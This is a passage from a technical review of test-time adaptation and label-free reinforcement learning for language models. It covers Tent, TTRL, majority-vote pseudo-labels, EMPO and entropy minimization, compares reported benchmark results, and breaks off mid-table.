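Su, Ji and colleagues (2023) repeated the noise and language tests in *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning* and reported results for each type of error and each language. Their starting scores match COLDQA's almost exactly, and Hai Ye worked on both studies, so they were probably retesting the same trained models. The table shows OIL's results on the large model.

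| Questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech-recognition errors | 53.5 | 69.8 | +16.4 |
| Synthetic typing errors | 72.9 | 73.2 | +0.3 |
| Synthetic translation errors | 70.3 | 70.1 | −0.2 |
| Clean English (XQuAD) | 75.4 | 75.9 | +0.5 |
| Chinese (XQuAD) | 61.5 | 68.7 | +7.2 |
| Thai (XQuAD) | 64.6 | 69.0 | +4.4 |
| Arabic (XQuAD) | 58.6 | 58.7 | +0.1 |
| Greek (XQuAD) | 63.8 | 62.6 | −1.2 |

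Almost all of the noise gain comes from speech-recognition errors, in both the synthetic and human-made versions. The large model was unusually bad at these questions before adaptation. The base model scored 67.1% on the synthetic ones, almost 14 points more than the large model. The larger noise gain in COLDQA may therefore reflect a weakness peculiar to the large model more than a general property of noise.

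The model seems to have had much of the ability it needed before adaptation. Su and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer overlaps the reference. On synthetic speech errors, F1 rose by 11.0 points, considerably less than exact match did. Some of the newly correct answers must therefore have overlapped the reference before adaptation but started or ended in the wrong place.

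Chinese and Thai account for about 96% of the total XQuAD gain across the 11 languages. Neither language is written with spaces between words, and exact match again rose more than F1, so better answer boundaries may explain part of this gain too.

### Synthetic against natural, or surface against content

Pseudo-labeling helped about as much when a person made the errors as when a program did. The large model gained 5.7 and 5.2 points on the two versions, and the base model gained 1.9 and 2.1. The difference between synthetic and natural shifts therefore explains little here.

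A contrast between surface and content fits better, with one qualification. Typing errors change only the surface, yet adaptation gained almost nothing on them, because they had lowered the large model's score by only about 2.4 points compared with clean English. Speech errors had lowered it by 22 points, and OIL recovered about three-quarters of that loss. Arabic had lowered it by 17 points, and OIL recovered almost none. The benefit of adaptation seems to depend on whether the model still has the ability that a question requires, in line with the structural reading.

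On SearchQA, F1 rose by 12.5 points, slightly more than exact match, so the model must have been finding answers it had previously missed, not just correcting the boundaries of answers it had already found. The format of search results might have confused a model that could otherwise answer the questions, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the difficulty came from the format or from a change in subject.

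The settings also weaken the comparison between types of shift. Tent and pseudo-labeling did badly on the five domains with the settings used for OIL, so Ye and colleagues cut the learning rate for both methods to one-tenth and didn't repeat batches. They relied on gold labels to make this choice, and it means that the noise and domain results come from different amounts of training. One benchmark with two related models can show that the vision pattern is possible in text, but not that it holds for models that write out their reasoning.

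### When adaptation fails

Tent's loss of 12.6 points on synthetic noise is the largest failure in COLDQA's main results, but Su and colleagues found that Tent gained 5.5 points with the same large model and the same data. With the base model, Tent gained on every test set in COLDQA but lost between 1 and 3 points on each of the noise and language sets in Su and colleagues' experiments.

Su and colleagues blame dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Tent usually leaves dropout on, and they found that the base model did better with less of it. This could explain their own losses, but not those of Ye and colleagues, who had already turned dropout off for Tent. Su and colleagues also updated only the normalization layers, but updating everything gave similar results. The remaining possible causes include the learning rate and the repeated updates on stored batches.

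Pseudo-labeling failed in a different way. Ye and colleagues also adapted models that they had first trained with xTune, a method that makes a model's predictions more consistent across altered versions of its input. On SearchQA, xTune raised the large model's score from 29.6% to 32.9%, but pseudo-labeling then lowered it to 18.3%. Without xTune, pseudo-labeling raised the large model from 29.6% to 41.3%. Starting from a higher score did not prevent the drop, and the unlabeled questions contained no obvious sign of it.

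OIL avoided this failure, scoring 33.7% on SearchQA after xTune. On speech noise, however, it depended heavily on its filter. The large model scored 62.1% on the human-made speech errors with the filter and 48.0% without it, barely above its unadapted score of 46.1%.

Perturbation consistency learning, which Su and colleagues proposed, computes the model's internal features for a question, adds random noise to a copy of them, and trains the model to give similar predictions for both versions. On the large model it gained 6.3 and 5.6 points on the two noise sets but only 0.7 and 0.1 on the two language sets. The gains are thus larger on noise than on language even when the objective rewards stable predictions instead of confident, low-entropy ones. The method also processed about nine times as many questions per second as OIL.

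A small average change can hide many changes to individual predictions. Su and colleagues tested the methods on finding names in text after replacing the original names with unfamiliar ones. Tent corrected 1,002 wrong predictions but made 1,038 correct ones wrong. Perturbation consistency learning corrected 1,432 and made 985 wrong.

### Adapting current language models to their prompts

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, use a different signal, the text of the prompt itself. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a prompt x of T tokens it is

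perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)).

TLM in effect does a little more pretraining on the test questions. It trains a small set of added parameters to lower the perplexity of the prompts, skipping those the model already predicts well. Because it never uses the model's answers, it can't directly reinforce a wrong one.

Learning to predict questions need not improve answers. Hu and colleagues argue that it should if the two tasks push the parameters in similar directions. After one small step with learning rate η, the log-probability of the correct answer y changes by approximately

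η × (gradient of log p(x)) · (gradient of log p(y | x)).

The answer becomes more likely when this product is positive. It was positive in 98.75% of 400 batches of questions about geography, agriculture, medicine and finance.

On those four subjects, TLM produced large gains in ROUGE, a measure of how much wording an answer shares with a reference. For Llama-3-8B, the score in medicine rose from 0.127 to 0.237. These gains are hard to interpret because an answer can move closer to the reference in style or length without becoming more correct. The results on GSM8K are clearer because each problem has one numerical answer. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 13.4 points across the four models that Hu and colleagues tested, but these are ordinary problems in clean English.

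TLM's gains were smaller in a later test by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*. The model had to answer each question as it arrived, whereas in Hu and colleagues' main experiments the model adapted to the test prompts before answering. With Llama-3.1-8B, TLM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.5% to 85.1% but lowered it on the Minerva math benchmark from 21.0% to 19.5%. The average ROUGE score on the four subjects rose only from 0.173 to 0.181.

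Tent's results were inconsistent here too. Hu and colleagues found that it cut Llama-3-8B's ROUGE score on medical questions to 0.011 but hardly changed its accuracy on GSM8K. They used a learning rate 50 times higher for specialist subjects such as medicine than for GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with accuracy on GSM8K falling to 70.2% and ROUGE almost unchanged.

One difficulty is that Tent's objective does not transfer exactly to models that generate text. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, show that the gradient of a response's entropy has two parts:

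∇H = E[Ĥ(y) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)],

where y is a sampled response, Ĥ(y) is the sum of its next-token entropies and E is an average over samples. Descending the second part makes the model more certain at each token of the responses it has sampled. Descending the first makes it more likely to produce responses along which it was already certain. Earlier methods typically used only one part. Using both, Huang and colleagues improved Whisper, a speech-recognition model, across more than 20 conditions that included background noise, accents and different languages.

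That is the closest recent design to COLDQA for a generative model, but transcription requires little reasoning. *SLM-TTA* (2025) addresses a similar problem in spoken language models and finds larger gains when the sound is more distorted.

### Reasoning in other languages

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, obtained far larger gains across languages than COLDQA did. They had Qwen2.5 models translate 1,000 English GSM8K questions into other languages and sample 32 answers per question in each language. Training used no gold labels and rewarded each answer with the logarithm of its share of all answers to the question across languages. On translated math problems, average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

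The structural reading can explain why a change of language behaves differently here. The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0% to 88.4% in Russian. Another method reached 89.2% by training the same model only on English reasoning, so the model probably knew how to solve the problems but had trouble doing so in Russian. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 19.8% to 17.6% in Swahili, and Elhady and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness in such languages to the original model's limited knowledge of them. The reward also differs from plain confidence, because answers in a strong language can outvote a wrong majority in a weak one.

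### The missing matched experiment

No published experiment appears to use one current language model and one label-free reward to compare the effects of noise, new languages and new subjects on reasoning tasks. Most tests vary the subject or difficulty of clean prompts. *TTRL* (2025), which rewards answers that match the majority, used competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks of mathematics and specialist knowledge.

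A matched experiment would make several versions of one set of problems, with typing errors, speech-recognition errors, and translations into languages that the model knows well and badly. The model would need a similar starting accuracy on problems from new subjects, and the experimenters could adjust the strength of the noise to match accuracy as well. Training on each version would use the same reward, learning rate and number of steps, with several random seeds. Gold labels would be used only to measure pass@1, maj@k and pass@k on held-out problems.

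The experiment would also need a control that COLDQA lacks. Label-free training can improve a language model on clean problems, as the GSM8K results show, so a gain on noisy prompts need not involve any adaptation to noise. The relevant quantity is

accuracy on noisy prompts after training on noisy prompts − accuracy on noisy prompts after training on clean ones,

with the same comparison for each language. New subjects have no clean version, so for them the control would be training on the original problems.

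The two readings of the vision pattern predict different results. If the literal reading is right, noise should show the largest gains even when starting accuracy is equal. If the structural reading is right, the type of shift should matter little after controlling for how far maj@k exceeds pass@1 before training. That gap measures how often the right answer is the model's most common answer but not one it gives reliably.

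## Training language models on their own majority answers

If a language model answers the same question many times, its majority answer is often more accurate than a single sample. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed taking this majority vote to improve a model's answers without training it. For PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, a vote over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2% with no worked examples in the prompt. Because the vote needs many samples for every question, researchers began training models to give the majority answer on the first attempt, using that answer as a pseudo-label.

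### Fine-tuning on majority answers

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to PaLM. They showed the model a few human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, sampled 32 solutions to each training question, and found the most common final answer. They then fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached this answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The table shows accuracy in percent on separate test questions in mathematics (GSM8K), reading with numerical reasoning (DROP), multiple-choice science and common sense (ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI).

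| Test set | One answer, before | After | Majority vote, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

After training, a single answer was about as accurate as the original majority vote, as expected from sharpening. But the majority vote also improved, by 1.1 to 7.7 points. Sharpening each question separately would leave its majority answer unchanged, so the model must have learned something that carried over to new questions. Much of the improvement came from the reasoning in the solutions. When Huang and colleagues trained only on final answers, accuracy on GSM8K reached 61.6% instead of 73.5%. Accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training set, such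 as the algebra questions in AQUA, where it went from 35.8% to 39.0%.

The method depends on a link between vote share and accuracy. On the GSM8K training questions, the majority answer's share of the 32 samples was a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy. The method also gives doubtful labels less weight, because each solution that agrees with the majority becomes one training example. A question contributes 30 examples if 30 of its 32 solutions agree, but only 8 if 8 agree. However, a wrong answer with a large majority still contributes many examples.

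Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also made use of the losing answers. For each problem, they sampled eight responses, picked one with the most common answer and one with the least common, and trained the model to prefer the common one. Each pair had a weight of

(votes for the common answer − votes for the rare answer) / number of samples,

so a 6-to-1 result counted for 0.625 and a 4-to-1 result for 0.375. In the first round, they dropped problems where the top answer had less than half the votes.

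Two rounds of this training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K. The same kind of training with gold labels reached 64.3%, and Huang and colleagues' method reached 56.7%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 19.7%, but this was also within a point of training with gold labels. Prasad and colleagues used labeled problems to choose the voting threshold and which saved version of the model to keep, so the method was not entirely label-free.

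The second round brought the model closer to its majority answers without improving them. Single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.0% to 63.9%, but the accuracy of an eight-sample vote fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. Vote accuracy fell by a similar amount with gold labels.

### When more votes help

Voting works well when a model's errors are scattered, because the correct answer only needs more votes than any other answer, even if that is less than half. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over 10 samples is correct about 76% of the time, and a vote over 40 samples about 99% of the time.

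Suppose the correct answer still has a probability of 40%, but one wrong answer has 45% and the remaining 15% is scattered. A vote over 10 samples is right about 43% of the time, slightly better than a single sample, because rare answers seldom win a vote. With more samples, the leading wrong answer becomes more likely to win, so accuracy falls to about 29% with 100 samples and about 4% with 1,000.

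*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the probability that the correct answer outvotes a particular wrong one approaches 1 if the correct answer is more likely, and 0 if it is less likely. Single-sample accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the outcome of a vote. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer always wins a large enough vote when the errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers, and always loses when they all fall on one.

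Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of majority-vote labels, separate the two sources of error. For a question with two possible answers, the probability that the vote is wrong is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most likely answer, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. If B is 0, the majority vote's error rate is V, so more samples help. If B is 1, the error rate is 1 − V, because the vote can be right only when the sampled majority differs from the model's most likely answer. A confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one, and Wang and colleagues conclude that B generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

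*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of majority voting rewarding a wrong answer. The problem asks for the number from 0 to 17 that leaves the same remainder as −11213141 when divided by 18. The correct answer is 13, but the most common sampled answer was 4, so a majority-vote reward gives 1 to every response that answers 4 and 0 to the correct ones.

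### TTRL, step by step

Huang and colleagues chose their labels once, before fine-tuning. Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, takes a new vote at every step and trains directly on the test problems, without their answers. One step works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each response receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
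4. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the responses, and the updated model writes the responses for the next vote.

*TTRL* reports results from 80 passes over AIME 2024, 30 over AMC and 10 over MATH-500. AIME is a difficult high-school competition, AMC is an easier one, MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The table shows pass@1 in percent, averaged over 16 responses per question, before and after training.

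| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

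The paper's headline result is a 211% improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The absolute scores are a better guide than the headline percentages, which have differed between versions of the paper and are very sensitive to the starting score when it is low. If the model had started two points higher, the same final score would have been an improvement of about 170%.

Other groups obtained similar results on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model's score rose from 30.6% to 72.9% in *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and from 32.2% to 72.6% in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

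### How a model can exceed its own initial majority

When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC with TTRL, its average accuracy (pass@1) ended more than 20 points above its initial maj@16, and maj@16 also rose during training. TTRL therefore does more than sharpen each question separately, since that alone could not raise pass@1 above the initial maj@k.

The rewards for a single question cannot explain this, because they reinforce whichever answer is already most common. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question can change its answers to another. If this turns a wrong majority into a right one, the next vote gives the model a correct label to learn from. Something similar probably happened in Press and colleagues' experiment with misclassified images.

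Some of what carries over may have little to do with mathematics. The *TTRL* paper divides MATH-500 into five difficulty levels and trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. A model that does worse on easy problems than on moderate ones is probably failing for some reason other than difficulty, such as reaching the token limit before it gives a final answer. Correcting such a habit would help on almost every question and could turn many wrong majorities into right ones at once.

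A model that has already learned better habits should then gain less. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests, the instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 73.2% on MATH-500, almost exactly the base model's score after TTRL, and TTRL raised it only to 77.9%. Wang and colleagues also tracked which AMC problems this model solved as it trained on majority votes. It gradually learned to solve most of the problems that its initial majority had got right, and occasionally solved others. It got worse on some problems, which they attribute to repeated training on wrong majority answers.

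Training on majority labels can work almost as well as training on gold labels, at least on problems of moderate difficulty. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much with TTRL as it did when trained on the same test problems with their true answers. Du and colleagues made a stricter comparison by training Qwen3-8B-Base on about 14,000 separate problems and testing it on standard benchmarks. On GSM8K, majority labels raised accuracy from 88.3% to 92.9%, and gold labels raised it to 93.8%. Gold labels matter most on hard problems, where the majority is most often wrong. On AIME 2024, majority labels raised accuracy only from 12.5% to 14.4%, while gold labels raised it to 20.4%.

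### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

A wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose ten samples give the answers 3, 3, 3, 7, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the correct answer is 7. The majority answer is 3, so the three responses with 3 wrongly receive a reward of 1, and the response with 7 wrongly receives 0. The other six are wrong answers that receive 0, as they should. Six of the ten rewards are therefore correct even though the label is wrong. In general, the proportion of correct rewards under a wrong label is

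1 − (share of the majority answer) − (share of the correct answer).

A wrong majority label can still produce a correct reward, because a wrong answer that differs from the label is still marked wrong. *TTRL* calls this a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Correct labels always produce correct rewards, so about 87% of the rewards on the wrongly labeled problems must have been correct. This rate was high because the model's answers were very scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of responses on average.

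However, reward accuracy overstates the quality of the training signal. About 13% of this model's initial responses to AIME problems were correct, so giving every response a reward of zero would also have been about 87% accurate, but the model would have learned nothing from GRPO.

In the ten-sample example, the majority label gives each response of 3 an advantage of about +1.53 and every other response, including the correct 7, about −0.65. The true label would give the 7 an advantage of +3 and all the others about −0.33. Training on the majority label therefore shifts probability to 3 from the correct answer as well as from the other rare answers. If training on such a problem is useful, the benefit has to come from its effect on other problems, perhaps because errors on different problems partly cancel.

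Lucky hits also become rarer as the model grows more confident. If the share of answer 3 rises to 90%, at most 10% of the rewards for that problem can be correct. Multiple-choice questions have a similar effect because wrong answers are spread over fewer options. This could be one reason for TTRL's small gains on GPQA, although a lack of scientific knowledge might explain them equally well.

Since a reward of 0 is more often right than a reward of 1, some later methods treat the two differently. *TTPO* (2026) reports that majority labels were wrong on about 85% of competition-level prompts, but that about 79% of the responses that disagreed with the label were also wrong, so penalizing them was usually correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if it passes a strict test of agreement, and penalizes responses that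 the model generated with high uncertainty.

### When TTRL fails

The *TTRL* paper gives two conditions under which the method fails. One is a poor choice of settings, especially the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, and the number of passes over the data. In the failed runs on AIME 2024, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high throughout training.

The other condition is too little prior knowledge of the task. In the experiment that split MATH-500 by difficulty, TTRL raised accuracy by 45.4 points at the easiest level but by only 16.8 at the hardest. The model started with similar accuracy at both levels, so room for improvement does not explain the difference. TTRL removed about 61% of the errors at the easiest level and 22% at the hardest.

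Starting accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a model knows enough to benefit from this training. Wang and colleagues tested TTRL on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 53.6% to 46.0%, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which started at 55.2%, rose to 65.9%. The smaller general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. The second score in each pair comes from the end of training rather than its best point, so it includes any collapse after an early gain.

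### Grouping answers by meaning

Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Entropy-minimized policy optimization (EMPO) extends the idea to free-text answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes EMPO as an extension of Tent's entropy minimization and of earlier work by Grandvalet and Bengio. For each question, the model writes several responses, and EMPO clusters those with the same meaning. Simple text rules do this for mathematics, and a small language model can do it for free text. A cluster's estimated probability is its share of the responses, and EMPO minimizes the entropy of these probabilities.

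To do this, EMPO gives each response a reward equal to its cluster's share of the responses. For the ten responses used earlier to illustrate GRPO (five with A, three with B and two with C), the rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the advantages are about +0.96, −0.64 and −1.44. If B is correct, EMPO still pushes the model away from it, but less strongly than a majority-vote reward does.

The average reward in this example is 0.38, the same as the single-sample accuracy of the calibrated three-answer model. The reward therefore starts out as a good measure of a calibrated model's accuracy, but it stops being one if training raises the shares without making the answers more accurate.

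Zhang and colleagues recognize that a model could earn high rewards by repeating a confident wrong answer. Their method, EMPO, therefore skips questions with very high entropy, whose answers are unreliable, and questions with very low entropy, where further training risks overconfidence. Skipping the low-entropy questions keeps EMPO from further reinforcing a wrong majority answer, but does not correct it.

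Unlike TTRL, which trains on the test set, EMPO trains on separate questions. Training on 20,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%. The conference abstract of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* gives different figures, 33.7% and 51.6%, but the gain is about the same. For general reasoning, training on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics, economics and the social sciences raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%, so training on agreement can produce large gains outside mathematics.

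Both models were base models, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish a response and state the answer in the expected form. Zhang and colleagues conclude that EMPO mainly makes the model choose good reasoning it had already learned in pretraining, and does not teach it new skills. They also used a larger model to help prepare the general questions, removing the hardest ones based on the length of its responses.

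### Refining the vote with the model's own signals

Several newer methods keep the TTRL loop but choose the label differently. The table shows their pass@1 in percent on AIME 2024, but the rows are not directly comparable because the models and test settings differ.

| Method | Model | Before | TTRL | Refined vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Qwen3-8B | 26.5 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| Dual Consensus | Qwen3-8B-Base | 12.5 | 19.8 | 22.8 |
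| Self-reflective TTRL | Qwen3-8B | 29.1 | 46.7 | 55.8 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is equivalent to solving one more problem every time.

SCOPE, the method in Wang, Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper, gives more weight to votes from confident responses. It splits each response into reasoning steps, measures how strongly the model favored a few tokens at each position, and averages this over the steps. An answer with two votes can beat one with three, but only if its responses are on average more than 1.5 times as confident. SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and labels each subgroup using a separate random sample of votes, so different subgroups can have different labels.

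Wang and colleagues found that 25.4% of the labels were correct when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with TTRL and 30.7% when it trained with SCOPE, so most labels were still wrong. SCOPE's confidence weights and subgroups both seem to be necessary. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, removing either one reduced accuracy from 52.7% to about 48%, barely above TTRL.

Dual Consensus looks for answers that survive a disturbance to the model. It samples 16 responses, makes a temporary copy of the model in which its most confident tokens are less likely, and samples 16 more from the copy. If an answer has shares p₀ and p₁ in the two samples, its score is the harmonic mean

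2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁).

Suppose answer A's share of the vote falls from 50% to 20% when the model is disturbed, while B's rises from 30% to 35%. A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.32, so B becomes the label even though A won the original vote. Responses with B receive a reward of 1, and those with A still receive 0.5. This can correct an error that depends on a few overconfident steps, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method reinforces a wrong answer if both samples agree on it.

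*Self-Harmony* (2025) also uses a harmonic mean, but compares answers to the original question with answers to a rephrased version. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 42.7% to 69.6% on MATH-500, close to the 71.8% it reached with gold labels. The comparison helps when an error depends on the wording of the question. However, the model may change the question's meaning when rephrasing it, which Du and colleagues describe as a frequent problem.

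Wu, Tan and colleagues introduced self-reflective TTRL in *Beyond Majority Voting* (not the SCOPE paper). The model summarizes one response for each distinct answer, then compares the summaries and chooses the most plausible. According to the formal description in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), the comparison uses the answers and their summaries but not the vote counts, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears 50 times. This method goes furthest toward correcting a wrong majority, but only if the model can recognize a good solution that it rarely produces. If the same misunderstanding affects both its solutions and its judgment, it can still choose the wrong answer.

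*TRUER* (2026) notes that methods such as Self-Harmony and self-reflective TTRL take their corrections from the model's own answers or judgments. These methods can reduce shared errors when the error changes with the question's wording or when the model judges solutions better than it writes them. They aren't guaranteed to remove those errors, because a model can be confident and consistent by all of these measures and still be wrong.

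These methods may also do well for reasons other than better labels. Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a method that makes smaller updates when the vote is close, without trying to detect confident wrong majorities. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods, including TTRL, in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of a refined vote's advantage could likewise come from more cautious training.

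Training on majority answers is also limited because the correct answer may not be among the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems with 16 responses each. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer was present in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the sampled answers could have found it. Dual Consensus has the same limit despite its second sample, since an answer missing from either sample has a harmonic mean of zero. Repeated training could still make a missing answer appear later, but Ma and Zhang did not test this because they never updated the models.

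One experiment tested whether more reasoning by the same model could correct the majority answer. Each model wrote eight further responses, and a new answer replaced the majority answer if at least five of them agreed on it. This rarely changed the answer. The new responses usually confirmed the original vote, and when that vote was wrong, they most often failed to agree on any answer. Having the model write programs and then running them worked better, correcting more answers than it made wrong.

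## Training language models to be more confident

Majority voting works only when a program can tell whether two answers match, which makes it hard to use for code and free text. Confidence rewards don't have this limit. They need only a prompt and the model's own response, because they are based on the probabilities the model gives to tokens as it writes. Like Tent, they rely on confident outputs usually being correct, but confidence in a piece of writing differs from confidence in a class.

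### Token entropy and answer entropy

Tent can lower a classifier's entropy only by moving probability between a fixed set of classes. A language model's token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and it can fall while the answer stays the same.

Suppose a model has to add 17 and 25. It gives the correct answer, 42, with probability 0.6, and 32 with probability 0.4. Whichever answer follows, it begins with "The sum is", "17 plus 25 is" or "It comes to", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy of the whole response has two parts:

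response entropy = answer entropy + average entropy of the wording given the answer.

In this example, response entropy is 0.67 + 1.03 = 1.70 nats, with 0.67 from the answer and 1.03 from the wording. If training makes the model always begin with "The sum is", response entropy falls by about 60%, but the probability of answering 42 is still 0.6. In a longer solution, the wording includes the reasoning, so making it more predictable can help or harm the answer.

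Rewarding low total uncertainty across tokens also favors short responses, while rewarding low average uncertainty favors padding. If the response above has ten tokens, its average entropy is 0.17 nats per token, and repeating it word for word would roughly halve that average. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried log-probability as the reward. Responses shrank rapidly when they rewarded the total and became too long when they rewarded the average.

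Sharpening whole responses can favor the less common answer. Suppose the model reaches 42 by six different solutions, each with probability 0.1, and 32 by only one, with probability 0.4. Squaring and renormalizing these probabilities raises 32 from 0.4 to 0.73, although a majority vote would choose 42. EMPO avoids this by grouping responses with the same meaning before it measures entropy.

### Three ways to lower token entropy

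Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, compared three methods that all start from the entropy of the next-token probabilities at position t,

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | earlier tokens) log p(v | earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, about 150,000 of them in Qwen2.5.

EM-FT fine-tunes a model on its own responses to unlabeled prompts. After the model writes a response, a gradient step lowers Σ Hₜ, the total entropy over the response. This makes the model more certain at each position, whether or not the response is good.

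EM-RL uses reinforcement learning instead, so it makes some responses more likely than others. It has two versions:

sequence reward = Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens)

token reward = −Σ Hₜ

Here yₜ is the token the model wrote. The two rewards are equal when averaged over the model's samples, but they differ on individual responses. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and writes the less likely one, the sequence reward for that position is −2.30. The token reward is −0.33 whichever token it writes. EM-FT and the token version of EM-RL each follow one of the two parts of the entropy gradient that Huang, Yu and colleagues separated in their work on speech recognition.

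EM-INF leaves the model's parameters alone. Before the model picks each token, it produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. EM-INF adjusts the logits by 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent on

loss = max(Hₜ, δ),

and then samples a token. The floor δ, usually between 0.1 and 0.5, stops the adjustment before all the probability goes to one token. Each step changes a token's logit in proportion to p(log p + H), where p is its probability. Tokens with a probability above e^(−H) therefore rise and the rest fall. The fall is steepest at p = e^(−(H+1)), so a token near that level can drop below one that was rarer. Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution but never changes the order of the tokens. Neither method changes which token is on top, so neither affects greedy decoding, which always takes the most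 probable token.

### Results against training with labels

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 math problems and a fine-tuned version of the same model on 25,000 programming problems. The reinforcement-learning methods sampled four responses per prompt, and EM-FT sampled one. The RLOO algorithm compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the math average also includes AMC and OlympiadBench.

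| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | Minerva | Math average | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 18.4 |
| GRPO, gold labels | 71.8 | 21.1 | 25.0 | 42.1 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
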